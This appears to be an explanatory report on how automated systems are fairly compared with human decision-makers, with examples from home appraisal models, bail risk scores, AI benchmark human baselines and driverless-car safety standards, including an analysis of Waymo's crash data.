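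Jackson (2024), in *Mind the Appraisal Gap*, matched appraisals to borrowers and found that in mostly minority neighborhoods, minority buyers were nearly twice as likely as White buyers to get a low appraisal. Elsewhere, Black and Hispanic buyers were less likely than White buyers to get one. Jackson warns that these differences don't prove discrimination. Appraisers' offices are mostly in White areas, so some of the differences could come from appraisers' unfamiliarity with other neighborhoods.

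AEI's researchers also objected that the contract price in studies of this kind includes any money the seller gives the buyer towards closing costs or repairs. If a buyer agrees to pay $300,000 and the seller gives back $9,000, the home's market price is $291,000, and an appraisal of $291,000 only looks low. Jackson subtracted these payments and still found the differences, so the payments can't fully explain them.

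Neither purchase study ran the same test on an AVM, so the studies show a problem with human appraisers but not that a model would do better.

### The models' own errors

AVMs also perform worse in many of the same neighborhoods. The Urban Institute, a Washington research organization, reported in 2020 that AVM errors were larger as a percentage of the home's price in majority-Black neighborhoods. This is partly because homes there tend to be cheaper, so the same dollar error is a larger share of the price. An error of $20,000 is 5% of a $400,000 home but 20% of a $100,000 home. The percentage matters to owners because lenders set loans as a percentage of value.

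Larger errors can hurt owners even when they are unbiased. If a model overvalues half the homes in a neighborhood by 15% and undervalues the other half by 15%, about half the owners who apply to refinance would be offered too small a loan, and the rest could borrow more than their homes can support. In a neighborhood with errors of only 5%, similar applicants would fare much better.

A 2022 follow-up by the Urban Institute added data on property condition and used more flexible machine learning. Both can make valuations more accurate, but the difference in percentage errors between majority-Black and majority-White neighborhoods remained, so poor records of condition are only part of the problem. Jackson notes that AVMs generally do worse where data is scarce, as it is for unusually cheap or expensive homes. Having few recent sales in a neighborhood makes valuation harder for both appraisers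 and models.

Zillow, the US property website, used its AVM to buy homes directly and lost more than half a billion dollars because it could not predict prices well enough. Buying homes at a model's valuations is a harsher test than measuring its accuracy, because owners who know what their home is worth can refuse low offers and are keen to accept high ones. A company whose model was right on average across all homes could still overpay for the ones it bought.

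Companies that sell AVMs publish accuracy figures too, and a lender should ask which homes those figures cover. The vendor in the New Century studies gave some estimates a confidence score from 50 to 99, but it scored only 8% of its estimates for 2000 and 65% of those for 2007, and it did not explain exactly what the scores meant. A vendor that reports errors only for homes with high confidence scores will look more accurate than it would if it reported them for every home. Commercial AVMs also use listings, so when they are tested on homes that have just sold, they may already have the asking price, much as an appraiser sees the contract. Their accuracy on those homes is weak evidence of how accurate they are for refinancing, where there is no listing.

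### When the sale price carries discrimination

Even the actual sale price may be the wrong benchmark. Perry, Rothwell and Harshbarger estimated in a 2018 Brookings Institution study that homes in Black neighborhoods were worth about 23% less than similar homes in White neighborhoods with similar amenities. Suppose a home would sell for $200,000 in a White neighborhood and $154,000 in a Black one. If an AVM or an appraiser values the home in the Black neighborhood at $154,000, the valuation matches the sale price but passes on the discount.

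Researchers dispute the size of the discount. AEI's researchers reduced the estimate to 13% by adding a proprietary score as a measure of socioeconomic status, then to 8% by adding the share of loans with a single adult borrower. At 8%, the home in the example would sell for $184,000. Brookings' *Biased appraisals and the devaluation of housing in Black neighborhoods* replies that nobody outside the company that produces the score knows how it works or whether it already includes the Black share of the population, and that the share of single borrowers is itself a proxy for race.

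If buyers pay less because a neighborhood has fewer jobs or worse schools, the price difference isn't simply a penalty for race. But where past discrimination made residents poorer, adjusting for their poverty also removes some of the effect of discrimination. Whether to adjust depends partly on whether the researcher wants to know how buyers behave now or how the neighborhood came to be poor.

The likely sale price is still the natural target for a lender, because it is what the lender could recover if the borrower defaulted. An owner might say that the home's true value is what it would fetch if buyers ignored the race of its neighbors. No one can observe that value, so neither appraisers nor AVMs can learn it from records. Whether owners should bear the difference between the two values is a moral question.

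The discount can also carry over into later valuations. Suppose a buyer and seller agree on $200,000, the appraiser says $188,000, and they settle on that. The sale enters the public record at $188,000. Other appraisers use it as a comparable sale and AVMs train on it, so one low appraisal lowers later estimates from both. If the deal collapses, there is no sale price to record, which is an instance of the selective labels problem. A later audit that checks the AVM against recorded prices will find that it performs well.

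### Tests that need no model as a yardstick

Researchers can test appraisers for bias without an AVM by having two of them value the same home. *Faulty Foundations*, a report by the National Community Reinvestment Coalition, a US fair-lending advocacy group, describes seven such tests with interracial couples who owned homes around Baltimore. In each test, the Black partner alone met one appraiser and the White partner alone met the other, with the decor changed to match the partner who was present. The home's true value is the same both times, so it can't explain a difference between the two appraisals.

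Appraisers also disagree for reasons unrelated to race, and seven tests are too few to average that out. If each appraiser's valuation is typically off by 10%, the average difference across seven pairs would have a standard error of about 5%. A gap of 1% to 4% would be indistinguishable from chance, and detecting a gap of 2% would take around 200 pairs.

According to the Baltimore Banner, Nathan Connolly and Shani Mott, Black professors at Johns Hopkins University, suspected bias in the appraisal of their home in 2021. They took down their photographs, had a White colleague stand in and hired a second appraiser, whose valuation was nearly $300,000 higher. Two appraisals can't show whether a gap comes from bias or ordinary disagreement between appraisers, though one that large is hard to explain as ordinary disagreement. Averages can also hide such cases. Ambrose and colleagues estimated a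 separate racial gap for each of 4,634 appraisers and found that 208 had valued Black owners' homes at least 30 points lower than comparable White owners' homes, and 104 at least 30 points higher. Many of these appraisers had few cases, so chance would produce extremes in both directions, but not obviously twice as many low ones.

Art auctions allow a fairer comparison, because a sale soon tests both valuations. Before an auction, the house's specialists publish an estimate for each painting. For *Biased Auctioneers* (2023), Mathieu Aubry, Roman Kräussl, Gustavo Manso and Christophe Spaenjers trained a neural network to predict prices from images of paintings and other facts about them. When the network valued a painting more highly than the specialists did, the painting tended to sell for more relative to their estimate and was less likely to go unsold. The network's valuations therefore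 contained information that the specialists' estimates lacked.

The specialists' errors were also predictable. A house that had underestimated an artist's work in the past tended to do so again, and the same was true of a house's errors in general. Someone with a list of past errors could therefore have improved the estimates without a neural network. The network helped most with artists whose prices were low and varied little. It helped less with artists whose prices were high and varied widely, where a specialist's knowledge is probably more useful.

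Auction estimates have complications that appraisals lack. An auction house may set a low estimate to attract bidders, which would look like an error in the data, and the estimate may influence what people bid. An auction does provide an outcome to check predictions against, but the price measures only what buyers were willing to pay, not whether it was fair. If collectors undervalued women's paintings, a network that learned from auction prices would too, and its predictions would match prices at the next auction.

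### The American rule

Refinanced homes are not auctioned a few weeks later, so how a lender tests its AVM depends partly on what regulators require. Six US federal agencies adopted a rule on this in 2024, which FHFA's *Quality Control Standards for Automated Valuation Models* (2024) summarizes. The rule carries out a requirement of the 2010 Dodd-Frank Act and took effect on October 1, 2025. Mayer Brown's *Mortgage Originators and Secondary Market Participants Take Note* (2025) explains that the rule covers any computerized model that mortgage originators or companies issuing mortgage-backed securities use to value a borrower's main home.

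These companies must have policies and controls meant to ensure a high level of confidence in the estimates, prevent manipulation of the data, avoid conflicts of interest, test random samples and comply with laws against discrimination. The rule sets no maximum error and names no baseline, so each company decides what to compare its samples with. It doesn't require an AVM to outperform a human appraiser.

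The government has since pushed for wider use of the models. On March 13, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on mortgage credit that directs banking regulators to expand alternative valuation models and drop unnecessary appraisals for low-risk transactions, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The order doesn't rewrite the 2024 rule, which the agencies would have to amend themselves. Dodd Frank Update's *Trade groups urge FHFA to streamline appraisal requirements* (2026) reports that by late May a coalition of financial services groups had written to FHFA asking it to move faster. The coalition's members stand to gain from quicker and cheaper valuations.

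More waivers and AVMs would also mean fewer appraisals, and so fewer inspections of homes' condition. A lender that tests its AVM against appraisals will carry over any bias the appraisers have. If it tests against sale prices, it will learn little about homes that never come up for sale and will treat any discount buyers apply to Black neighborhoods as correct.

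## How can human performance be measured fairly?

In the selective labels problem, people see an outcome only where the human decision allowed it to occur. After an arrest in the US, for example, a judge usually decides whether the defendant goes home or waits in jail for trial. The court finds out whether defendants who go home come back on the appointed date, but nobody finds out whether those who wait in jail would have. Lenders have a similar gap in their records, because they never learn what a refinanced home would have sold for.

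### Seventy released, thirty unknown

Suppose judges release 70 of 100 defendants, and 14 of the 70 miss court. A rule based on the defendants' records would also release 70 people, but not the same 70.

| | Rule would release | Rule would jail |
|---|---|---|
| Judges released 70 | 55, of whom 6 missed court | 15, of whom 8 missed court |
| Judges jailed 30 | 15, outcomes unknown | 15, outcomes unknown |

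The judges' decisions led to 14 missed court dates. The rule would have prevented 8 of them by jailing 15 people whom the judges released, but it would also have released 15 people whom the judges jailed. The rule's total would be 6 if all of those people came back to court and 21 if none did, so the rule could be much better than the judges or much worse.

The rule's total depends on what an analyst assumes about the 15 people the judges jailed. If they would have behaved like the people the judges released, one in five of whom missed court, they add three missed dates and bring the rule's total to nine. But judges hear things that aren't in the file, such as a defendant's plan to leave the state. If they jailed these 15 for good reasons and nine would have missed court, the rule's total would be 15 and it would do worse than the judges.

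In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) describes advising, as a graduate student, a company that made very small loans. Repayment records showed whether the software was right to reject applicants the loan officers had approved, but not whether it was right to approve applicants the officers had refused, because those applicants never received loans. A default costs the lender money and appears in the data, while refusing a good borrower mostly hurts the applicant and leaves no repayment record. A comparison based only on recorded outcomes will therefore count the lender's losses and miss the applicant's.

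### New York's lenient judges

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) offers a partial solution to the problem. The researchers studied about 750,000 defendants who came before New York City judges between 2008 and 2013. The judges released about three-quarters of them. State law required judges to consider only whether a defendant would return to court, so the researchers used missed court dates as their main outcome.

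Their method had four steps:

1. They trained a machine learning model on released defendants to predict who would miss court. It used the current charge, the defendant's past record and age.
2. They ranked the judges by leniency. Judges work shifts, so those who sit in the same court at similar times see similar mixes of defendants, much as if the court had assigned cases by lot.
3. They took the defendants whom the most lenient judges had released, whose outcomes they knew, and had the model jail the riskiest until it was releasing as few people as a stricter group of judges.
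4. They compared the missed court dates among the people still free with those among the people the stricter judges had released.

In an invented example, lenient judges release 90 of every 100 defendants, and 18 of those released miss court. Strict judges release 80, and 14 miss court. The model picks ten of the lenient judges' 90 to jail, and seven of those ten had missed court. The model therefore leaves 80 people free, the same number as the strict judges, but with 11 missed court dates instead of 14. This comparison can be made without anyone having to guess what a jailed person would have done.

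The judges released nearly half of the 1% of defendants whom the model rated riskiest, and more than half of those released then missed court. Kleinberg and colleagues simulated a rule for the whole city that could cut missed court dates by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or cut the number in jail by up to 41.9% with no increase in missed dates.

The citywide figures are less certain than the comparison between groups of judges, because the rule would release some people whom every judge might have jailed. The researchers had to estimate how those people would behave, although they also checked how much worse than expected their behavior would have to be to wipe out the gains. Even in the comparison between judges, the model chose only among people the lenient judges had already released. The ten defendants those judges jailed may have included people whose risk was obvious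 in the courtroom but not on paper. The result is good evidence that a model can improve on strict judges after light human screening, and weaker evidence about a model working alone.

### What counts as a judge's mistake

Judges may also have had aims other than preventing missed court dates. Suppose a judge jails a man who is likely to come back to court but has threatened his former partner. If he would have returned, the decision is an error by this measure, even if jail kept the partner safe. Kleinberg and colleagues tested this objection by looking at other outcomes. They found that a rule could reduce every category of crime, including violent crime, while also reducing racial disparities in jailing. Their test covers only aims that show up in the records, so it leaves out a judge's wish to keep a single parent at home or to spare someone a lost job.

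Using new arrests as the outcome raises a different problem, because an arrest depends on the police as well as the defendant. Suppose 20% of released defendants in each of two neighborhoods commit a new crime, but police arrest half of these offenders in one neighborhood and a quarter in the other. The arrest rates are then 10% and 5%. A model trained on arrests will rate people from the first neighborhood as twice as risky, and will look accurate when tested against arrests. A judge who correctly treats the two groups alike will look less accurate, because the benchmark shares the model's bias, as sale prices can in housing.

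Label bias occurs when the outcome recorded in the data differs systematically from the real one. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* argues that giving a model more facts can then make its predictions of the real outcome worse, contrary to the common view that a model can ignore facts it doesn't need. For example, if police patrol some areas more heavily, a defendant's address can help a model predict arrests while making it worse at predicting crime.

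Records of missed court dates depend less on policing than arrest records do, because the court itself notes who is absent. This criticism therefore applies less to the New York result, though it still applies to the study's findings about crime.

### What risk scores did in real courtrooms

The New York rule existed only in a simulation, but Kentucky was an early example of a state giving judges risk scores in real cases. A 2011 law there made a risk assessment a mandatory part of the bail decision. Megan Stevenson examined more than a million cases for *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018). Judges changed how they set bail, but the share of defendants they released rose only slightly, and the change faded as they returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and crimes by released defendants also increased. Kentucky got little of the gain predicted in simulations, partly because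 judges could still override the scores.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) gives stronger evidence, from 1,891 first-arrest cases in a randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. In a random half of the cases, the judge saw a recommendation based on the Public Safety Assessment, a score that uses age and eight other facts, mostly about criminal history. In every case, the judge either released the defendant without payment or required cash bail. The error rate is the share of defendants who were given unnecessary cash bail or were released and then arrested for a new crime.

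Randomization lets researchers compare the two groups even though they don't know how people given cash bail would have behaved if released. Suppose there are 100 defendants in each group. Without the score, the judge releases 70, and 56 of them are not arrested again. With the score, the judge releases 75, and 60 are not arrested again. Because defendants were assigned at random, about the same number in each group, N, would avoid a new arrest if released. The judge demanded needless bail from N − 56 people without the score and N − 60 with it, which is four fewer whatever N is. There was also one more new arrest with the score, 15 instead of 14, so the score reduced errors by three overall. A real trial needs far more than 100 people in each group to rule out chance.

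In Dane County, seeing the recommendation made the judge agree with it about 5.6 percentage points more often but had no detectable effect on the error rate. Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimated what would have happened if the court had followed every recommendation. They could give only a range, as in the example of the 15 unknown defendants, but the score alone would clearly have led to more needless cash bail than the judge's own decisions. Given the same facts, the language model Llama 3's decisions were also harsher than the judge's.

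The judge's decisions were better overall if needless bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as releasing someone who is then arrested. Below that ratio, the data don't show whether the judge or the score did better. The score was not clearly better at any ratio the researchers tried, from 0.01 to 100. These are interim results from about 40% of the trial's cases, and the researchers present them as an illustration of the method.

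The Dane County trial doesn't refute the New York study. Kleinberg and colleagues made their New York model release as many people as the judges did, while the Public Safety Assessment, the score used in Dane County, recommended cash bail more often than the judge imposed it. Some of the score's disadvantage may therefore come from a harsh cutoff rather than poor ranking. The New York model also learned from a huge number of local cases, while the Public Safety Assessment is a simple points score. Together the two studies suggest that a well-trained model can rank defendants better than judges can, but that this is little evidence about the score a particular court uses.

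### Giving people the same test as a machine

Researchers who test AI systems on fixed questions avoid selective labels, because people and models can answer the same questions and the correct answers are known. But the researchers also decide the conditions in which people work, and those conditions can change whether people or models perform better.

In 2025 Kevin Wei and colleagues reviewed 115 studies that compared AI models with people and concluded that most claims of "superhuman" performance rested on weak or poorly documented human baselines. They recommend that researchers recruit enough people who suit the claim they want to make, give people and models comparable instructions, time and tools, pay people in a way that encourages effort, and report all of this. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological abilities, developers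 should report much of the same information and explain why if they leave out a human baseline.

How long people see an image can be enough to reverse a result. Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HumanVQA*, took 960 questions about images from existing AI tests and gave people two possible answers to each. They varied how long people saw the image and whether people read the question first.

| Time with the image | Question shown before the image | Human accuracy |
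|---|---|---|
| 0.08 seconds | No | 66.9% |
| 0.08 seconds | Yes | 68.7% |
| As long as they wanted | No | 75.8% |
| As long as they wanted | Yes | 81.0% |

Of the 20 AI models tested on the same questions, 13 beat people who had only a glimpse, but only six beat people who read the question first and took their time. Most published tests don't give readers enough information to tell which comparison they are looking at. Kang and colleagues checked 101 reports on tests of this kind, and 52 had no human baseline. Another 28 gave a human score but not the number of people it was based on, and only one report mentioned a time limit.

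People can do better than they did under even the most generous of these conditions. On a test that asks about tiny details in large images, participants in the new study never got above 61%, while the test's creators reported human accuracy of about 99%. The participants couldn't zoom in, and some of the details may have been too small to see on the screen. Some questions had also been cut down to two possible answers, and restoring the full list lowered human accuracy by 16 to 21 percentage points, so a person and a machine need the same answer format.

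Recruitment, pay and tools also matter. *ABC-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI systems can do biology tasks with security risks, hired biologists with a PhD or similar experience. It paid them $200 per finished task and allowed up to five hours, so someone who used all the time earned $40 an hour. A flat fee gives people little reason to spend another hour checking their work. *TasteVal*, the test of research design described earlier, valued its experts' time at $119 an hour and paid them to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the field before they started.

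Both of these tests barred people from using AI to do the work being measured, though the experts in *TasteVal* directed an AI coding assistant, as the models did. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), participants build AI agents for a simulated business user. The human participants could use Claude Opus 4.8, the model that powered the competing AI system. That system scored lower than the better of two people on most tasks. Because people could use the model, the comparison shows what a person can add to it rather than what people can do without AI. A test of current human practice should allow the tools people in that job now use, which in many jobs include AI.

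Unfamiliar tools can also hold people back. In *TasteVal*, software rejected experiment descriptions that were too vague to carry out. It rejected an average of 5.6 per attempt from human experts and 0.5 from Claude Opus 5.5, the best model. The human rejection rate was 69% lower in the last quarter of the computing budget than in the first, so the experts were learning the system. Rejections didn't use any of the computing budget, which limits how much unfamiliarity could have affected the results, but a practice task beforehand would have made the comparison fairer.

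### Average, best or everyone combined

A 2025 mathematics competition shows how much a comparison between people and AI depends on the human figure that researchers report. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes how about forty strong mathematics students and specialists worked in eight teams on 23 very hard problems. They had four and a half hours and could search the internet and write code, but could not use generative AI. The top three teams won prizes of $400 to $1,000. OpenAI's o4-mini, then among the best models but long since overtaken, solved five of the 23 problems, or 22%.

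| Human baseline | Problems solved | Result for the model |
|---|---|---|
| Average team | 19% | Slightly ahead |
| Best team | 26% | Behind by one problem |
| Any of the eight teams | 35% | Behind by three problems |

All three comparisons are accurate, but each has a problem. No team had specialists in all four advanced fields, so the average probably understates what a well-chosen team could do. The combined figure gives people eight tries at each problem, while the model had one. Epoch AI thought the fairest figure for this competition was between 20% and 30%, which would make the contest roughly a tie. Adjusting for the harder mix of problems in the competition raised the average team's score to about 30%, but the same adjustment gave the model 37%, and it actually scored 19% on the full test. The adjustment was clearly unreliable, and with only 23 problems there was no good way to fix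 it.

Using the best person's score as the baseline also makes it depend on how many people take part. Suppose everyone has the same skill, the average score is 60, and luck typically moves a score by 10 points. The best of ten people will score about 75 on average, and the best of 100 will score about 85. It would be fairer to compare the best person's score with the model's best score from the same number of attempts.

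The organizers of ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games in which players have to work out the rules for themselves, originally compared AI systems with the second-best of ten first-time players, The Decoder reported. They left out the top player so that one exceptional result would not set the standard. After nearly a million scored attempts, ARC Prize acknowledged in *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* that luck still played too large a part. In at least one level, an early choice that players had no way to assess could put the best score out of reach. ARC Prize's newer *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* uses the median instead, and reports that the model finished 96% of levels in fewer actions than the median person tested.

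### Questions to ask of a human baseline

Anyone who reads that a machine has beaten people can ask four questions:

1. Did people and the machine decide the same cases? If the outcomes come from past human decisions, ask how many of the machine's choices nobody could check, and what happens to the result if all of those went badly.
2. Did they have the same information? This includes time, tools and practice as well as facts. If the aim is to replace a working professional, people should have at least what they have on an ordinary day.
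3. Did the evaluator count the same harms on both sides? Look for harms that fall on someone outside the organization, and for aims the human decision-makers had that the score ignores.
4. Which people were they? Ask how many took part, how the researchers chose and paid them, and whether the reported figure is an average or a best result. If it is a best result, ask whether the machine had as many tries.

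## Which driver should a driverless car be compared with?

British lawmakers had to choose a human standard of driving before they could let cars drive themselves with nobody watching the road. The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which advise on legal reform, reported in January 2022 after a four-year review of the law on driverless cars. According to the UK government, they asked the public about three possible standards. A driverless car could be required to be as safe as a competent and careful human driver, as safe as a human driver who doesn't cause a fault accident, or safer overall than the average human driver.

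In a hypothetical city, the average driver has four crashes per million miles and causes two of them. A careful and competent driver causes only 0.5 but is still hit by other people twice, for a total of 2.5. A driver who never causes a crash still has two. A driverless car with three crashes per million miles would be safer than the average driver but less safe than the other two.

Everyone who answered the commissions agreed that driverless cars should be safer than human drivers in general, but disagreed about how much safer. The commissions therefore recommended a law requiring the transport secretary to publish a standard, which left the choice to ministers.

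### The careful and competent driver in law

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 narrowed that choice by requiring the transport secretary to write a statement of safety principles with two aims. Authorised vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and their use should make Britain's roads safer than they would otherwise be.

These aims use different baselines, so a car can meet one and fail the other. In the invented city, a car that crashes three times per million miles would make the roads safer whenever it replaced an average driver, but it would crash more often than careful drivers do. A car that crashes 2.5 times per million miles would match careful drivers, but it could still make the roads more dangerous if most of its passengers would otherwise have taken the train.

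In June 2026 the government published a draft statement that would require driverless cars to be equivalent to careful and competent drivers. The draft defines that standard by behavior, not by a crash rate. Its ten principles include obeying the Highway Code, spotting hazards early, adapting to the weather and behaving predictably. Under the tenth, any comparison with human drivers should use data that come from similar places and represent British drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding. If ministers keep that wording, a company couldn't rely on showing that its cars crash less than drivers as a whole, including drunk drivers.

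The government gave several reasons for not setting a higher standard. Nobody had defined one, and people suggested many of the same behaviors for it as for careful and competent driving. A higher British standard could also add to international requirements, which would delay the cars and their safety benefits.

It also rejected a numerical target, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. Police collision records are incomplete, crash figures arrive only after the cars are on the road, and British trials are too small to produce enough data. If careful drivers had one serious-injury crash every five million miles, a fleet would have to drive about 15 million miles without one before a statistician could say with 95% confidence that it was safer.

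Examiners can test behavior before a car carries any passengers, which is the main advantage of the government's approach. The approach's weakness is the assumption that cars which behave like careful and competent drivers will have as few crashes as those drivers. Passing a driving test doesn't guarantee that a person will drive safely. The Royal Society for the Prevention of Accidents (RoSPA), a safety charity, told the UK government that one in five new drivers has a crash in the first year, although all of them have passed the test. A machine could also drive smoothly for an examiner but fail in a rare situation that any person would handle.

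The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more specific human benchmark for automated lane-keeping systems. It defines a careful and competent driver as someone who drives well enough to enter the training program for driving examiners. This gives assessors a real group of people to compare the system with.

### The same driver in international rules

The draft of the first global rules for fully driverless vehicles, as quoted by the British government, required the systems to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that a United Nations forum adopted the rules on June 24, 2026, and that they take effect in January 2027. A UN official told Xinhua that Canada, China, the European Union, Japan, the UK and the United States had endorsed them (*UN official hails 1st global driverless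 vehicle rules, praises China's role*, 2026).

Manufacturers must also show that their systems pose no unreasonable risk, using test results, audits of how they manage safety, and monitoring once the cars are in use. This requirement doesn't compare the car with a human driver. A car could match careful drivers overall and still fail it, for example if engineers knew of a dangerous fault and left it unfixed. The FIA, the international motoring federation, welcomed the rules in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) but called them a beginning and not a definitive validation of the technology.

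ITS UK, the trade body for transport technology, supported Britain's draft statement in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026), published on September 10. As of early December, the government doesn't appear to have announced a final version.

### What the public hears in "careful and competent"

For the Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026), researchers held six workshops with 84 people in Leicester, Stirling and rural Norfolk, and met drivers and non-drivers separately. Before the workshops, 38% of those surveyed thought careful and competent driving was a reasonable benchmark for driverless cars. Afterwards 73% did, and the share unsure fell from 45% to 17%.

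Much of the increase probably came from the researchers showing participants a chart that ranked careful and competent driving well above average driving. People accepted the standard once they understood this. Without this explanation, they disagreed about what "careful and competent" meant. One participant thought half of all drivers were careful and competent, while others thought the phrase should describe the top 5%. Most drivers in the workshops believed that the majority of British drivers already met the standard, but none of the non-drivers in Leicester did.

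Participants also tended to treat the standard as near perfection. When the researchers described a road incident, people rarely accepted any excuse and said that a careful and competent driver would have avoided it. The researchers warned that regulators need to set realistic expectations. When the 84 participants chose the evidence they would trust most, the most common choices were independent certification (35) and real-world safety outcomes (16). Only 11 chose a comparison with a careful and competent driver. The sample was small and not representative, but the results suggest that people care at least as much about who checks the cars as about which human driver they are compared with.

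Organizations raised stronger objections. RoSPA called careful and competent driving "a floor, not a ceiling", because even good drivers have lapses of attention and machines don't get tired. It accepted that a higher standard might delay driverless cars but argued that early accidents could interrupt their introduction and damage public trust. Some of the 80 responses to the UK government's earlier call for evidence compared driverless cars with trains and aircraft, which the public expects to be much safer than human drivers. Others suggested checking the quality of a company's engineering before release and comparing its cars with human drivers later, when there is enough data.

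### How to build an average driver

Crash rates for driverless cars mostly use the standard that Britain rejected, the average driver. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, publishes the most detailed comparison. It builds its benchmark in four steps:

1. Count the passenger vehicles in police-reported crashes in the counties where Waymo operates, on the types of road it uses. Freeways are left out.
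2. Divide by the miles that passenger vehicles drove on those roads.
3. For injury crashes, add an estimate of those that nobody reported to the police.
4. Give more weight to the areas where Waymo's cars drive most.

The first step is to count crashed vehicles rather than crashes, because a crash often involves more than one vehicle. In 2022 the United States had about 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, but 3.3 crashed vehicles. A robotaxi company that recorded 2.5 crashes per million miles would look about 30% worse than people if compared with the crash rate and 24% better if compared with the vehicle rate. The vehicle rate is the fair comparison because the company counts a crash whenever one of its cars is involved.

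The third step corrects for unreported crashes. NHTSA, the US road safety agency, estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police, so Waymo divides the recorded rate by 0.68. This raises the benchmark from about 2.6 to 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, and increases how far Waymo's crash rate falls below it from 74% to 82%. The estimate is national, and the true share of unreported crashes may vary from city to city. Waymo makes no such correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments, so those human benchmarks are probably a little too low.

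The fourth step can change which driver looks safer. Suppose a city's drivers have six crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs. If people do 20% of their driving downtown, the city average is 2.8. If robotaxis do 70% of their driving downtown, people driving the same mix of streets would average 4.8. A robotaxi with three crashes per million miles then has a slightly higher crash rate than the city average, but a much lower one than people driving the same mix of streets.

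Crash rates are generally higher late at night, but Waymo can't adjust its human baseline for time of day because public mileage figures are annual averages. None of its cities has much snow, so the comparison can't be applied to winter driving in snowier places.

### Waymo's record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Average driver | Difference |
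|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |

The first row works out to about three crashes, compared with 58 for average drivers over the same distance. Three is a small count, but chance can't explain a gap that large. Even if Waymo was lucky and its cars would normally have had nine such crashes, the reduction would still be about 85%. The count could rise a little, because Waymo needs a police report to classify an injury as serious and marks a case as unknown if it can't get one in time.

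Waymo doesn't yet publish a separate result for deaths because they are too rare to compare on their own. At the recent national rate, average driving would lead to roughly three deaths over that distance.

The company chose these methods and has an interest in the result, so an independent check is valuable. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, did one for crashes between 2021 and 2024. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read companies' descriptions of their crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They compared the reportable crashes with police records of human drivers' crashes and found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile, the figure mentioned earlier.

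In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), researchers examined 736 crashes on public roads with the automation switched on and judged only 22% of them likely to be reportable. Most of the rest were minor contacts that a private driver would have ignored. Waymo had 64 reportable crashes in about 50 million driverless miles. Allowing for chance in a count that small, the true reduction compared with human drivers could be anywhere from about 59% to 75%.

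Judgments about which crashes are reportable add more uncertainty. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model to apply a similar test to a larger set of crash descriptions, and the model marked 27% as reportable or possibly reportable. If the same proportion applied to Waymo's driverless crashes, the 68% advantage would shrink to about 60%, which is still large.

### One fleet, different cities

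The insurers' results vary much more between cities than the overall figure suggests. The last column of the table recalculates them using a careful driver with half the average crash rate as the baseline. Nobody has measured such a driver, and the figure of half is only for illustration.

| City | Waymo's figures: injury crashes against the average driver | IIHS: reportable crashes against the average driver | IIHS result against a driver with half the average rate |
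|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 71% lower | 76% lower | 52% lower |
| Los Angeles | 65% lower | 71% lower | 42% lower |
| San Francisco | 90% lower | 35% lower | 30% higher |
| Austin | 84% lower | 4% higher | 108% higher |

In Phoenix and Los Angeles, Waymo's cars are safer than both the average driver and the careful driver. In San Francisco, they are safer than the average driver but less safe than the careful one, so the verdict there depends on the baseline. We can conclude little from the Austin result because Waymo began operating there only in 2024 and had few crashes to count.

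San Francisco is Waymo's best city in its own data but one of its weaker ones in the insurers' data. Weighting by area may be part of the reason. The insurers' researchers used regional mileage, and their published summary mentions no adjustment for particular streets. If Waymo's cars worked mainly in the most crash-prone parts of the city, this comparison would make them look less safe than they are. The two sources also count different kinds of crash over different periods, and an advantage in avoiding injuries can be larger than one in avoiding minor damage.

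A careful driver would have to be 5.6 times as safe as the average driver to have as few injury crashes as Waymo's cars, and about 20 times as safe to have as few serious injury crashes. Careful drivers are probably not that much safer, since some of their crashes are other people's fault. So the choice between the average and the careful driver matters less for injury crashes in these cities than for all reportable crashes.

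### Cars with nobody inside

A human-driven car always has someone in it who can get hurt, but a robotaxi is often empty, on its way to a passenger or a charger. Jang used federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024 to measure how much this matters. Jang compared 167 of the 576 driverless car crashes in those years with a selected set of crashes of human-driven vehicles. The driverless cars' crashes looked much milder, with injuries in 28.1% of them compared with 65.6% of the human-driven crashes.

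But 87 of those 167 cars were empty. In the 80 crashes with someone aboard, the share with an injury rose to 43.8%. That narrowed the gap with human drivers from 37.5 percentage points to 21.8, so empty cars explain about 42% of the original gap. Trips with passengers may also follow different routes at different times and speeds, so comparing empty and occupied cars is imperfect.

This finding concerns how severe crashes are, not how often they happen. By a rough calculation, if all of Waymo's crashes caused injuries as often as those of its occupied cars did, its injury rate would rise from 0.67 to about 1.04 per million miles, still 72% below the average driver's 3.77. Waymo makes a similar point using airbags, which can deploy whether or not anyone is inside. Its rate of crashes with airbag deployment is 82% below the benchmark, so empty seats can't be the main reason for its advantage.

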